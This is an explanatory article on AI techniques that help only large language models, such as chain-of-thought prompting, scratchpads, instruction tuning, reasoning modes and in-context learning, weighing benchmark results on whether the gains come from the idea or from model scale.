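# AI Techniques That Work Only in Large Models: Is the Gain Due to the Idea or to Scale?

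## Techniques that need a large model, and the question of credit

In 2022, a prompt containing eight worked solutions raised the score of Google's large language model PaLM 540B on a test of school mathematics problems from 17.9% to 56.9%. With the same prompt, the score of PaLM 8B, a much smaller model in the same family, fell slightly, from 4.9% to 4.1%.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate reasoning steps before it gives its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that it helps large models a good deal and leaves small ones no better off, or worse. It is the best-known of several techniques with this pattern. Others are in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt; reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains a model on its own attempts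 and rewards the correct ones; and self-critique, where a model judges its own answer, usually to revise it. For each of these techniques, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the idea and how much from the size of the model.

### What a language model is, and how people measure its size

A language model is a computer program that takes in a passage of text and estimates how likely each token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. Repeatedly picking a likely token, adding it to the passage and running the program again generates longer text.

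The predictions come from a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as layers of connected information-processing nodes. Each connection's strength is a number, and these numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. During training, an algorithm, not a programmer, sets them by working through an enormous quantity of text and adjusting them whenever the network predicts badly. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. PaLM 8B has 8 billion and PaLM 540B has 540 billion.

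Large models also need more training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). In the early 2020s, training compute ranged from about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs for a tiny model to 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for PaLM 540B. "Scale" here means parameters, training data and training compute together.

Within one model family, training compute tends to rise with parameter count because developers often train every size on the same text. In LaMDA, another Google family, the 68B model has 1,700 times the parameters of the 40M model and took about 1,500 times the compute. Any comparison of a small and a large LaMDA model therefore varies both parameters and compute. Across families, the two can vary separately. DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70B parameters and its predecessor Gopher has 280B, yet each took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs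 to train. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey of what large models can do and small ones cannot, discusses this pair and concludes that no single number fully measures scale.

### Base models, prompting and further training

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information and can continue almost any passage, but it has so far been trained only to predict what comes next.

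A user can get more out of such a model without changing its parameters by prompting, which means choosing the text that the model continues. An ordinary few-shot prompt shows a few questions with their answers and then poses a new question. In one example from the chain-of-thought paper, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt also explains that two cans of three make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new problem, in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 after the ordinary prompt, but after the chain-of-thought prompt it works through the subtraction and addition and gets the correct answer, 9.

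Wei and colleagues did not fine-tune any model for these experiments, so the two conditions differ only in the wording of the examples. Prompting techniques are unusually easy to study because anyone can apply or withhold them without changing the model.

Further training, by contrast, changes the model's parameters. Fine-tuning continues training a base model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and a reward signal is used to make good attempts more likely. Researchers can still see how the model performs without the technique by testing the base model, but they are then comparing two different models.

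Instruction tuning helped only the larger models tested in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021). (Jason Wei, a lead author, was also first author of the chain-of-thought paper and the survey.) The researchers rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as plain instructions ("Please translate this sentence to French"), fine-tuned models on the mixture, and tested them on types of task left out of the training. Performance on these unseen tasks improved at 68B and 137B parameters but got worse at 422M, 2B and 8B. The researchers tentatively suggest that learning about 40 training tasks used up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

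Some fine-tuning techniques start to work in far smaller models. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to do sums on a "scratchpad", a stretch of text before the answer that holds the intermediate results. To add 29 and 57, the model writes 9 + 7, puts down 6 and carries 1, then writes 2 + 5, adds the carry to get 8, and states 86. The team fine-tuned models of between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Past a critical size, the models with a scratchpad could add. Models trained on the same sums without a scratchpad failed even at 1 billion parameters. On sums of nine and ten digits, which were not in the training data, accuracy with the scratchpad kept rising with model size, while models without it failed completely.

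### The 2022 definition and its thresholds

The term "emergent" for this pattern comes from the survey by Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes this definition as the most used in the academic literature. Wei and colleagues also call a technique emergent if, until the model is large enough, it brings no improvement or does harm compared with the same model without it.

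In symbols, let S(n, 1) be the score of a model with n parameters when it uses the technique, and S(n, 0) its score when it does not. The gain from the technique at that size is

g(n) = S(n, 1) − S(n, 0).

The technique is emergent if g(n) is zero or negative at every size below some size threshold n* and positive from n* upward. The threshold is specific to one model family and one task. For PaLM on the mathematics test, g is −0.8 points at 8B and +39.0 points at 540B. The definition allows the plain score, without worked steps, to change as models grow, and PaLM's rose from 4.9% to 17.9%.

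The survey lists thresholds for more than a dozen techniques. The selection below runs from the smallest to the largest.

| Technique | What it involves | Model family | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad, 8-digit addition | Fine-tuning on written-out sums | LaMDA | 40M | 8.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Open-book fact checking | Giving the model reference text to check a claim against | Gopher | 7.1B | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
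| Judging its own answers | Asking the model how likely its proposed answer is to be true | Anthropic's models | 52B | 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Instruction following | Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions | LaMDA | 68B | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Chain of thought, mathematics problems | Worked examples in the prompt | LaMDA | 68B | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | Asking for reasoning steps without giving examples | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
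| Learning from explanations | Adding an explanation after each example answer in the prompt | Gopher | 280B | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

The largest threshold is 7,000 times the smallest in parameters, but the thresholds don't rank how demanding the ideas are. The scratchpad and chain of thought both have the model write out its steps before answering, and both figures come from the LaMDA family, yet the chain-of-thought threshold is 1,700 times the scratchpad threshold. The scratchpad models were trained on 100,000 examples of a single mechanical procedure, while the chain-of-thought models had eight examples in a prompt and had to solve many kinds of word problems.

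Whether a scratchpad helps also depends on the amount of training data. When Nye and colleagues trained a 137B model on only 374 tasks to predict the output of real Python programs, it got 5% right with a scratchpad and 10% without one. The model was more than 3,000 times the size of the one in the table's first row, yet it needed more training data before the scratchpad helped. Some later summaries overlook these differences. Berti and colleagues group scratchpads with techniques that help only above 100B parameters, which is inconsistent with the 40M in the survey's own table.

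The thresholds are also imprecise, because researchers could test only the sizes that existed. The chain-of-thought experiments used LaMDA models with 422M, 2B, 8B, 68B and 137B parameters. Worked steps lowered the 8B model's score on the mathematics test from 3.2% to 1.6% and raised the 68B model's from 5.7% to 8.2%. The turning point therefore lay between 8B and 68B, and 68B is only the smallest tested size that showed a benefit. The survey's text rounds the same result up to about 100B. The threshold for explanations is even less precise, because the Gopher family has no model between 7.1B and 280B.

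### Why the figures are historical

All these numbers describe models of 2022 and earlier, and the people who compiled them did not present them as constants. Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability first appears is "not an immutable property of the ability", and that better data, architectures or training methods could bring it down. They already had examples. On 14 tasks from a large public test collection, LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B scored close to chance while PaLM 62B, with fewer parameters and less training compute than either, did better than chance. Instruction following had needed 68B parameters in the original experiments, and within months another team induced similar behaviour in an 11B model with a different architecture. (Whether the jumps are real at all, or partly come from the way tests award marks, is a separate dispute.)

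The decline has continued. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still states that chain of thought works only in sufficiently large models, but adds that the required size keeps shrinking as methods improve and developers fine-tune models to reason this way. By November 2026, Google's Gemma 4 offered a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, in sizes from 2.3B parameters up. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on generating text with a single chip, lists three models with 1.7B to 4B parameters that reason by default.

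These small models are not directly comparable to PaLM 8B in the 2022 experiment, because their developers trained them to reason, whereas PaLM 8B was only prompted. That training may itself depend on a large model. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that this can transfer reasoning to models with orders of magnitude fewer parameters. A 2B model trained this way can run without a large model but needed one for its training. A falling size threshold is therefore weaker evidence against the importance of scale than it seems.

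Bengio and colleagues report that earlier improvements came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in initial training, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from training after the base model is finished and from extra computation when the model is used. If techniques now account for more of the progress, it matters more whether they succeed because of the idea or because of scale.

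### The question

In the PaLM results, the 8B model scores 4.9% with an ordinary prompt. Switching to the 540B model adds 13.0 points, while adding worked steps to the 8B model's prompt lowers the score by 0.8 points. Making both changes adds 52.0 points. About 40 of those points therefore appear only when the technique and the large model are used together.

People give three answers when asked what deserves credit for those 40 points, or for any other gain that needs both a technique and a large model. Some credit the idea, because they think the technique produced the gain and the large model was a condition for it. Others credit scale, because they think the ability came with the larger model and the technique merely brought it out. A third group thinks the gain belongs to neither alone, because it exists only when the two are combined, and any way of dividing it between them is a convention.

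## Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand for their 2022 prompt and put the problem to solve after them. The model continues the pattern of the examples by writing steps before its answer. One problem given to the models asks how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets from a 4-foot wire. PaLM 62B wrote that Tracy cut the wire into 6-inch pieces, then it multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. PaLM 540B converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and correctly answered 8. Both models followed the examples' format, but the smaller one didn't convert feet to inches.

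Models with far fewer than 62B parameters tend to go wrong sooner. Wei and colleagues found that these models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and that many outputs repeated themselves or never reached an answer. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from OPT-1.3B. The question asked what a single bee soon turned out to be, and option (a) was "swarm". The model wrote that the answer must be a swarm of bees, then that only "soft drink" describes a swarm of bees, and then chose (c), "countryside".

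Written steps can help because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer Tracy's question immediately, it must do both the conversion and the division before it produces the first digit. If it writes "48 inches" first, that number becomes part of its input for the next token, and only the division remains. The drawback is that a wrong number also becomes part of its input.

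### The 2022 results

Wei and colleagues tested five model families: PaLM, LaMDA, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and UL2, a 20B Google model. Their hardest mathematics test was GSM8K, a set of school problems that take two to eight steps to solve. The PaLM scores quoted at the start are also from GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of these problems solved.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary prompt | Chain of thought | Difference |
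|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350M | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3B | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| UL2 | 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| LaMDA | 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| PaLM | 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| Codex | not disclosed | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

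Within each model family, chain-of-thought prompting lowers the scores of small models and raises those of large ones, but parameter count is a poor predictor of results across families. PaLM 62B gained 20.3 points, while the slightly larger LaMDA 68B gained 2.5. LaMDA 137B has more than twice the parameters of PaLM 62B but solved fewer than half as many problems.

The jump from −1.6 to +31.3 in the GPT-3 rows can't be attributed to size alone, because the 175B model came from a later release than the three smaller ones and its training also differed. The researchers also had to presume the parameter counts, since OpenAI's model names don't state them. PaLM and LaMDA give cleaner comparisons.

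The threshold also depends on the problems. In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting lowered PaLM 8B's score on GSM8K but raised it on all four of the other mathematics sets. On MultiArith, a set of easier problems that still need several operations, PaLM 8B rose from 4.2% to 15.8% and PaLM 62B from 7.3% to 73.7%. On problems with a single operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without it. Worked steps are useful on problems that are too long to answer at once but whose individual steps the model can mostly manage. GSM8K contained too few such problems for PaLM 8B to benefit.

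### What the written steps contribute

A chain-of-thought prompt makes the model produce more text, so the gain might come from the extra computation rather than the reasoning. To test this, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. LaMDA 137B solved 6.4% of GSM8K problems this way, compared with 6.5% with the ordinary prompt and 14.3% with written reasoning steps.

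Worked examples might instead help just by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. If so, the steps should help even when they come after the answer. On GSM8K, LaMDA 137B scored 6.1% with prompts that put the reasoning after the answer and 5.4% with prompts that asked for only an equation before the answer. Equation-only prompts did help on simpler datasets, where the equation follows easily from the question.

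The dots are the weaker of these controls, because nobody had trained the models to use them. *Ceiling of a Task* tests the same idea on models trained to reason.

In that 2026 paper, replacing the chains of thought of four open models (1.5B to 32B parameters) with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain, even though the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. The models evidently depend on the content of the statements, and much less on their order or the amount of text.

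The exact wording of the examples matters less than one might expect. When two other members of the 2022 team wrote their own steps for the same eight problems, LaMDA 137B scored 15.5% and 17.6%. It scored 11.1% with a deliberately terse version, which was still better than with the ordinary prompt. Wording mattered more on some other tasks. Two of the researchers failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, while a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

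### Why worked steps can lower a weak model's score

Errors compound across a chain of steps. As an illustration, suppose that a problem takes k steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p regardless of the others, and that one wrong step makes the answer wrong. The model then answers correctly with probability p<sup>k</sup>.

| Reliability of each step | Two-step problem | Five-step problem |
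|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 70% | 49% | 17% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% |

Suppose also that the model is right 5% of the time when it guesses the answer directly. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, writing out five steps lowers its score from 5% to 3%. At 70% per step the score rises to about 17%, and at 90% to about 59%. Writing out the steps helps only when the model gets each one right more than about 55% of the time (the fifth root of 0.05). On a two-step problem, 50% per step is enough to raise the score from 5% to 25%. This fits the results for PaLM 8B, which loses accuracy on GSM8K and gains on easier sets.

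Wei and colleagues read 45 of PaLM 62B's wrong solutions and attributed 20 to misunderstanding the problem, 18 to a single missing step and 7 to other faults, such as repetition. In one solution with a missing step, the model calculated a grocery bill with a 25% fee and a delivery charge but left out the $4 tip, so it answered $53 instead of $57. PaLM 540B corrected a substantial share of the errors in every category. The missing steps fit the compounding explanation well, but the misunderstandings fit it less well, since a model that starts by misreading the question will probably get everything after that wrong too.

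The researchers also had a Python program redo the arithmetic in each chain. On SVAMP, a set of shorter word problems, this raised UL2 20B's accuracy from 12.5% to 28.3%, which means many of its chains had the right plan but contained arithmetic errors. On the longer problems in GSM8K, the same correction raised accuracy only from 4.4% to 6.9%, so better arithmetic alone would not have been enough for the model to do well there.

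By 2026 much smaller models had become far more reliable. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K problems grouped by number of steps. When the model had to answer at once, it solved 54.2% of one-step problems and 18.0% of those with four to six steps. When it could write out its reasoning, it solved 97.9% and 91.5%. Under the assumptions of the illustration, a 91.5% success rate on five-step problems means that each step is right about 98% of the time.

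A mathematical result also supports the idea that long problems need written steps. In 2024 Chen, Peng and Wu proved that a transformer, the type of network used in these models, cannot carry out certain long sequences of dependent operations in a single pass, and that writing out intermediate results makes such tasks far easier. Kurtulush calculates that, for the models in the study, this result applies only to prompts longer than 10 to the power of 10<sup>34</sup> tokens. The theorem therefore explains why written steps might help, but it cannot be used to predict any of these scores.

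### Training small models to write steps

The size thresholds reported in 2022 apply to models that had to learn the technique from a prompt. Even then, training made it work in smaller models. Kurtulush cites a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues in which a 6B model solved 20.6% of GSM8K when fine-tuned on worked solutions, but only 5.2% when fine-tuned to give just the answer. PaLM 8B, which had only the eight examples in its prompt to learn from, solved 4.1% when prompted to write out its steps.

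Li and colleagues used smaller models, with 125M to 1.3B parameters, and GPT-3 175B as their teacher. They gave GPT-3 a handful of worked examples and had it write 30 chains of thought for every question in a training set. They discarded the 34% to 45% of chains that led to a wrong answer and fine-tuned the small models on the rest. The table shows the percentage of questions that OPT-1.3B answered correctly on three multiple-choice tests of commonsense and elementary science.

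| | CommonsenseQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Before training, ordinary prompt | 20.5 | 9.7 | 2.8 |
| Before training, chain-of-thought prompt | 17.9 | 39.6 | 12.6 |
| After training on answers only | 63.0 | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| After training on one chain per question | 68.2 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| After training on up to 30 chains per question | 67.0 | 83.8 | 67.0 |

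Before training, the model did no better than guessing with either kind of prompt. Some scores were far below chance, apparently because the model often failed to name one of the options. Since any training on these questions raises the score a lot, the fair baseline for training on reasoning is training on answers alone. Compared with that baseline, training on reasoning added 4.0 points on CommonsenseQA, 24.8 on QuaRel and 6.8 on OpenBookQA. The gain on CommonsenseQA appeared at all three model sizes tested, including 125M.

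Oddly, the teacher did not benefit from its own reasoning on CommonsenseQA. GPT-3 scored 82.1% with an ordinary prompt and 77.6% with a chain of thought. The small model nonetheless learned more from those chains than from bare answers. The result is narrow, because Li and colleagues trained a separate habit for each kind of question, and it needed a model more than a hundred times larger to supply the reasoning. (Whether a gain of that kind counts for the idea or for scale is a question for later.)

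### Thinking modes

Each model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released in 2025, has two modes that use the same parameters. In thinking mode, which is like Gemma 4's, the model writes a chain of thought in a marked section before the answer. In "non-thinking" mode, that section stays empty. The table shows each mode's percentage scores on MATH-500 and on the 2024 AIME, a much harder competition for strong school students.

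| Model | MATH-500, non-thinking | MATH-500, thinking | AIME 2024, non-thinking | AIME 2024, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55.2 | 77.6 | 3.4 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.0 | 93.4 | 13.4 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.8 | 97.0 | 25.0 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.4 | 97.4 | 29.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.6 | 97.2 | 31.0 | 81.4 |

Thinking improves scores on both tests at every size, even for the 0.6B model, which is less than a tenth the size of PaLM 8B. Which size gains most depends on the test. On MATH-500, the smallest model gains 22.4 points and the 32B model only 8.6, since the larger model has little room left to improve. On the AIME, the smallest gains 7.3 points and the 32B model 50.4.

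Switching off Qwen3's thinking mode, unlike withholding the worked examples in 2022, suppresses a behavior that its developers trained extensively. The smaller Qwen3 models were trained by distillation. They first learned from the outputs of larger Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and then generated their own answers while an algorithm adjusted their token probabilities towards those of the 32B or 235B model. The larger models had learned to reason partly through rewards for correct answers, a method covered in its own section below.

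Non-thinking mode probably includes some reasoning too. When Kurtulush limited Qwen2.5-7B to 64 tokens, too few for real working, it solved 16.8% of a sample of problems from MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 is drawn. Qwen3-8B scored 87.4% on MATH-500 in non-thinking mode, with no such limit. Qwen3-8B is newer, but a gap that wide suggests that it still wrote out steps in its visible answer. If so, the Qwen3 table compares long reasoning with short reasoning and understates the total contribution of writing out steps.

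Pretraining has also improved. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which has not yet been trained to think, scores 59.6% on GSM8K, slightly above the 56.9% that PaLM 540B scored with chain-of-thought prompting. Google's Gemma 3 1B, a larger base model from the same year, scores 2.2%. At this size, training data can evidently matter more than parameter count.

### Below one billion parameters

Results for the smallest models are mixed. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models of 140M, 360M and 950M parameters on carefully chosen public data. Their 950M model scored 15.5 on the AIME, while two older open models with 1.5B and 1.7B parameters scored below 1. The final training for reasoning raised the 950M model's GSM8K score from 61.6% to 67.5%, but the 140M model's score fell from 16.3% to 4.1%. The test settings for the base and final models may differ, so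 the size of that drop is uncertain, but the drop looks much like the losses of the small models in 2022.

The Qwen team's 2026 model card, *Qwen3.5 0.8B* on Hugging Face, also reports gains and losses. Thinking raised the 0.8B model's score from 29.7% to 42.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. It lowered the model's score from 52.1% to 44.0% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a length limit. The 2B model in the same family improved on both tests, rising from 61.2% to 78.6% on IFEval. Thinking is off by default in the 0.8B model, and the Qwen team warns that this model is more prone than the larger ones in the family to "thinking loops", in which it may never finish its answer. Wei and colleagues described much the same failure in small models in 2022.

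Reasoning before answering does not make up for a model's small size, either. The reasoning versions of Qwen3.5 scored 9 at 0.8B parameters, 16 at 2B, 27 at 4B and 32 at 9B on the general index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models.

### Where the technique helps and where it hurts

The August 2026 study by Kurtulush compares tasks as well as model sizes. It tests instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B. The models either had to answer within 32 to 64 tokens (256 for code) or could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows how many percentage points the reasoning added.

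| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (writing Python functions) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

Chain-of-thought prompting now raises Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K by 68 points, whereas in 2022 it lowered GPT-3 6.7B's by 1.6. Part of the gain arises because newer models are trained to write out their reasoning and do badly when a short output limit cuts it off. But Qwen2.5-7B's 91.1% with reasoning is far above any score in the 2022 table. Memorised answers do not explain the gain, because the model still gained 65.4 points when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems.

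The code results are the shakiest in the study, though they look like a size threshold between 7B and 32B. They cover only 164 problems, and without reasoning the 7B model oddly beat the 32B model by 74.4% to 62.2%. The 256-token limit may have hurt whichever model writes longer functions. Size is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 8B model, barely larger than the 7B, gained from reasoning. Kurtulush calls the 7B model's loss with reasoning genuine but unexplained.

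An earlier draft of the study reported that chain of thought seriously harms performance on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but this result came from a faulty scoring program. The program took the first standalone capital letter from A to D in the output as the model's answer. Models often begin their reasoning by listing the options, so the program repeatedly recorded their answer as A. Long outputs are harder to score than short ones, so part of any reported loss from reasoning could be due to scoring errors like this.

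Newer models can also score lower with thinking on, particularly on short tasks that they already do well. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored higher with thinking off, and Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same in both modes on four tasks where it was already close to the maximum. Similarly, chain-of-thought prompting did not change PaLM 540B's score on single-operation problems.

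Large size thresholds still appear on unfamiliar and difficult tasks. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) has models sort astronomical observations into five classes, with thinking on and off. Three of the largest models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B, gained 7 to 12 points from thinking. Qwen3.5-35B scored about the same either way, and Qwen3.5-4B did clearly worse with thinking on. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the threshold for this task lies between 35B and 397B parameters, as high as many of those reported in 2022. However, the 35B model uses only about 3B of its parameters for any one token.

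## In-context learning

A chain-of-thought prompt works because the model continues the pattern of the examples in its prompt. The examples don't have to contain reasoning. For instance, a prompt can consist of a few film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then one unlabeled review. The most likely next token tends to be the right label for the last review. The model retains nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone.

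Two different processes could produce that label. In task recognition, the model uses the reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" to identify the task as judging sentiment, then applies what it learned from the many examples of that task in pretraining. In task learning, the model learns from the pairs which reviews go with which label, so it should perform equally well with "foo" and "bar" as the labels. The two processes depend on model size in very different ways.

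### GPT-3 and its smaller versions

OpenAI's GPT-2, a 1.5B-parameter model from 2019, could do some tasks from a prompt alone, but badly. It correctly answered 4% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions set. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether this ability would grow with size. They trained eight models of 125M to 175B parameters, the largest being GPT-3, and compared each model's scores with and without examples in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 29.9% on Natural Questions with 64 examples in the prompt.

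The table gives percentage scores with no examples and with 15 to 64 examples, depending on the task. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. The SAT analogies are multiple-choice questions from an American college entrance test, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Parameters | LAMBADA | SAT analogies | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 42.7 → 22.0 | 35.6 → 30.5 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 0.7 → 2.0 |
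| 1.3B | 63.6 → 57.0 | 44.1 → 40.6 | 19.7 → 32.1 | 0.9 → 4.5 |
| 2.7B | 67.1 → 78.1 | 50.0 → 48.4 | 31.3 → 42.3 | 1.1 → 8.9 |
| 13B | 72.5 → 81.3 | 52.7 → 53.5 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 15.4 → 55.5 |
| 175B | 76.2 → 86.4 | 53.7 → 65.2 | 64.3 → 71.2 | 76.9 → 100.0 |

Across 42 benchmarks, average scores rose faster with model size when the prompt contained examples. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models are better at learning from context, though they warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure. The claim that in-context learning needs a large model comes from this result.

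Results on individual tasks are less uniform. On LAMBADA, examples lower the smallest model's score by about 20 points and raise the largest model's by about 10. This looks like a size threshold between 1.3B and 2.7B, but above it the gain stays at 9 to 11 points up to 175B. On the analogies, only the 175B model clearly benefits, though with 374 questions, differences of two or three points mean little. On TriviaQA, examples help at every size, and the 13B model gains more than twice as much as the 175B model.

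Small models scored lower on LAMBADA when given examples, partly because the format changed. Without examples, the models continued the passage. With examples, the passage ended in a blank and an arrow, which lowers the score of a model that doesn't pick up this convention. A single example lowered the score at every model size, including 175B.

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 was learning tasks from the prompt or recognising them. They noted that translation must come from pretraining, but they also tested invented tasks that are unlikely to appear in any training text, such as recovering "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 solved 8% of these puzzles from an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with 100 examples. With the same 100 examples, the 13B model solved 27% and the 125M model 0.1%. The improvement from examples looks like learning, and it depends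 heavily on size. Size was not always enough, since even GPT-3 almost never restored a word spelled backwards.

### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found a way to measure the two processes separately. Suppose that a prompt contains inputs x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>k</sub> with labels y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>k</sub>, and that the model must label a new input x. If it only recognises the task, its prediction depends on which inputs and labels appear, but not on how they are paired:

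p(y | x, {(x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>)}) = p(y | x, {x<sub>i</sub>}, {y<sub>i</sub>}).

If a model is only recognizing the task, giving the examples random labels should not lower its accuracy, so the researchers measured recognition by accuracy with random labels. To measure learning, they kept each input paired with the correct label but replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, which they reassigned for every prompt. They also removed any wording that hinted at the task. They ran both tests, and an ordinary version with true labels, on 16 classification datasets with GPT-3 models and Meta's OPT (350M to 66B) and LLaMA (7B to 65B) models.

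Recognition hardly changed with size. With eight randomly labelled examples, the 350M GPT-3 model already beat chance by about 10 points and the 350M OPT model by about 5, and neither larger models nor more examples improved much on that. Learning depended more on size. When the labels were arbitrary, adding examples made little difference to small models but steadily improved large ones. With 16 examples, GPT-3 175B and OPT-66B did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the true labels.

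This helps explain an apparent conflict in the literature. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that random labels barely reduce accuracy, which suggested that in-context learning is entirely recognition. Pan and colleagues point out that most of those experiments used 16 examples and models with 13B parameters or fewer, a range in which in-context learning relies mostly on recognition.

The gain from learning also depends on the task: it rose steeply with model size for judging sentiment, and more slowly for the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The test also does not establish what happens inside the model. Pan and colleagues concede that a large model might match the arbitrary labels to a concept from pretraining, which would be a more sophisticated kind of recognition.

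### Reversed labels

Arbitrary labels keep the model from using its prior knowledge of what a label means, while reversed labels contradict that knowledge. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), a paper by Google researchers, tested reversed labels on six tasks with two possible answers each. The researchers put 16 examples of each answer in the prompt and swapped the labels on a growing share of them, up to 100%. At 100%, every positive review in a sentiment task is labeled "negative". The researchers still marked answers against the true labels, so a model that relies on its prior knowledge keeps its score, and a model that follows the prompt falls below 50%. A model that is right 80% of the time with normal labels would drop to 20% if it followed the reversal perfectly.

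Small models' scores stayed fairly flat and often did not fall below chance even with every label reversed. The score of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The lowest score among the PaLM models was 31%. PaLM is again the cleaner comparison, because its three sizes share the same training data and procedure. It is surprising that larger models' scores fell more, since these models presumably have firmer prior knowledge to overcome.

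The one exception was SUBJ, a dataset in which models classify sentences as subjective or objective. Every model in every family, including the smallest, followed its reversed labels to some extent. The researchers had no explanation for this. Models may have only weak expectations about what "subjective" and "objective" should mean in such a prompt, so there is little to override. That would fit with another of their results. When they replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", SUBJ was among the tasks on which even small models beat chance. If so, tests with reversed labels measure the strength of a model's prior knowledge as well as its ability to learn.

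When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the model size needed varied widely between tasks. PaLM needed 540B parameters to beat chance at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but its score for detecting hate speech jumped between 8B and 62B. Another task used no language, only lists of numbers labelled according to whether their weighted sum, with hidden weights, exceeded a cutoff. PaLM 8B and PaLM 540B both managed lists of up to eight numbers. The largest Codex model managed lists of 64, so something other than parameter count must have mattered.

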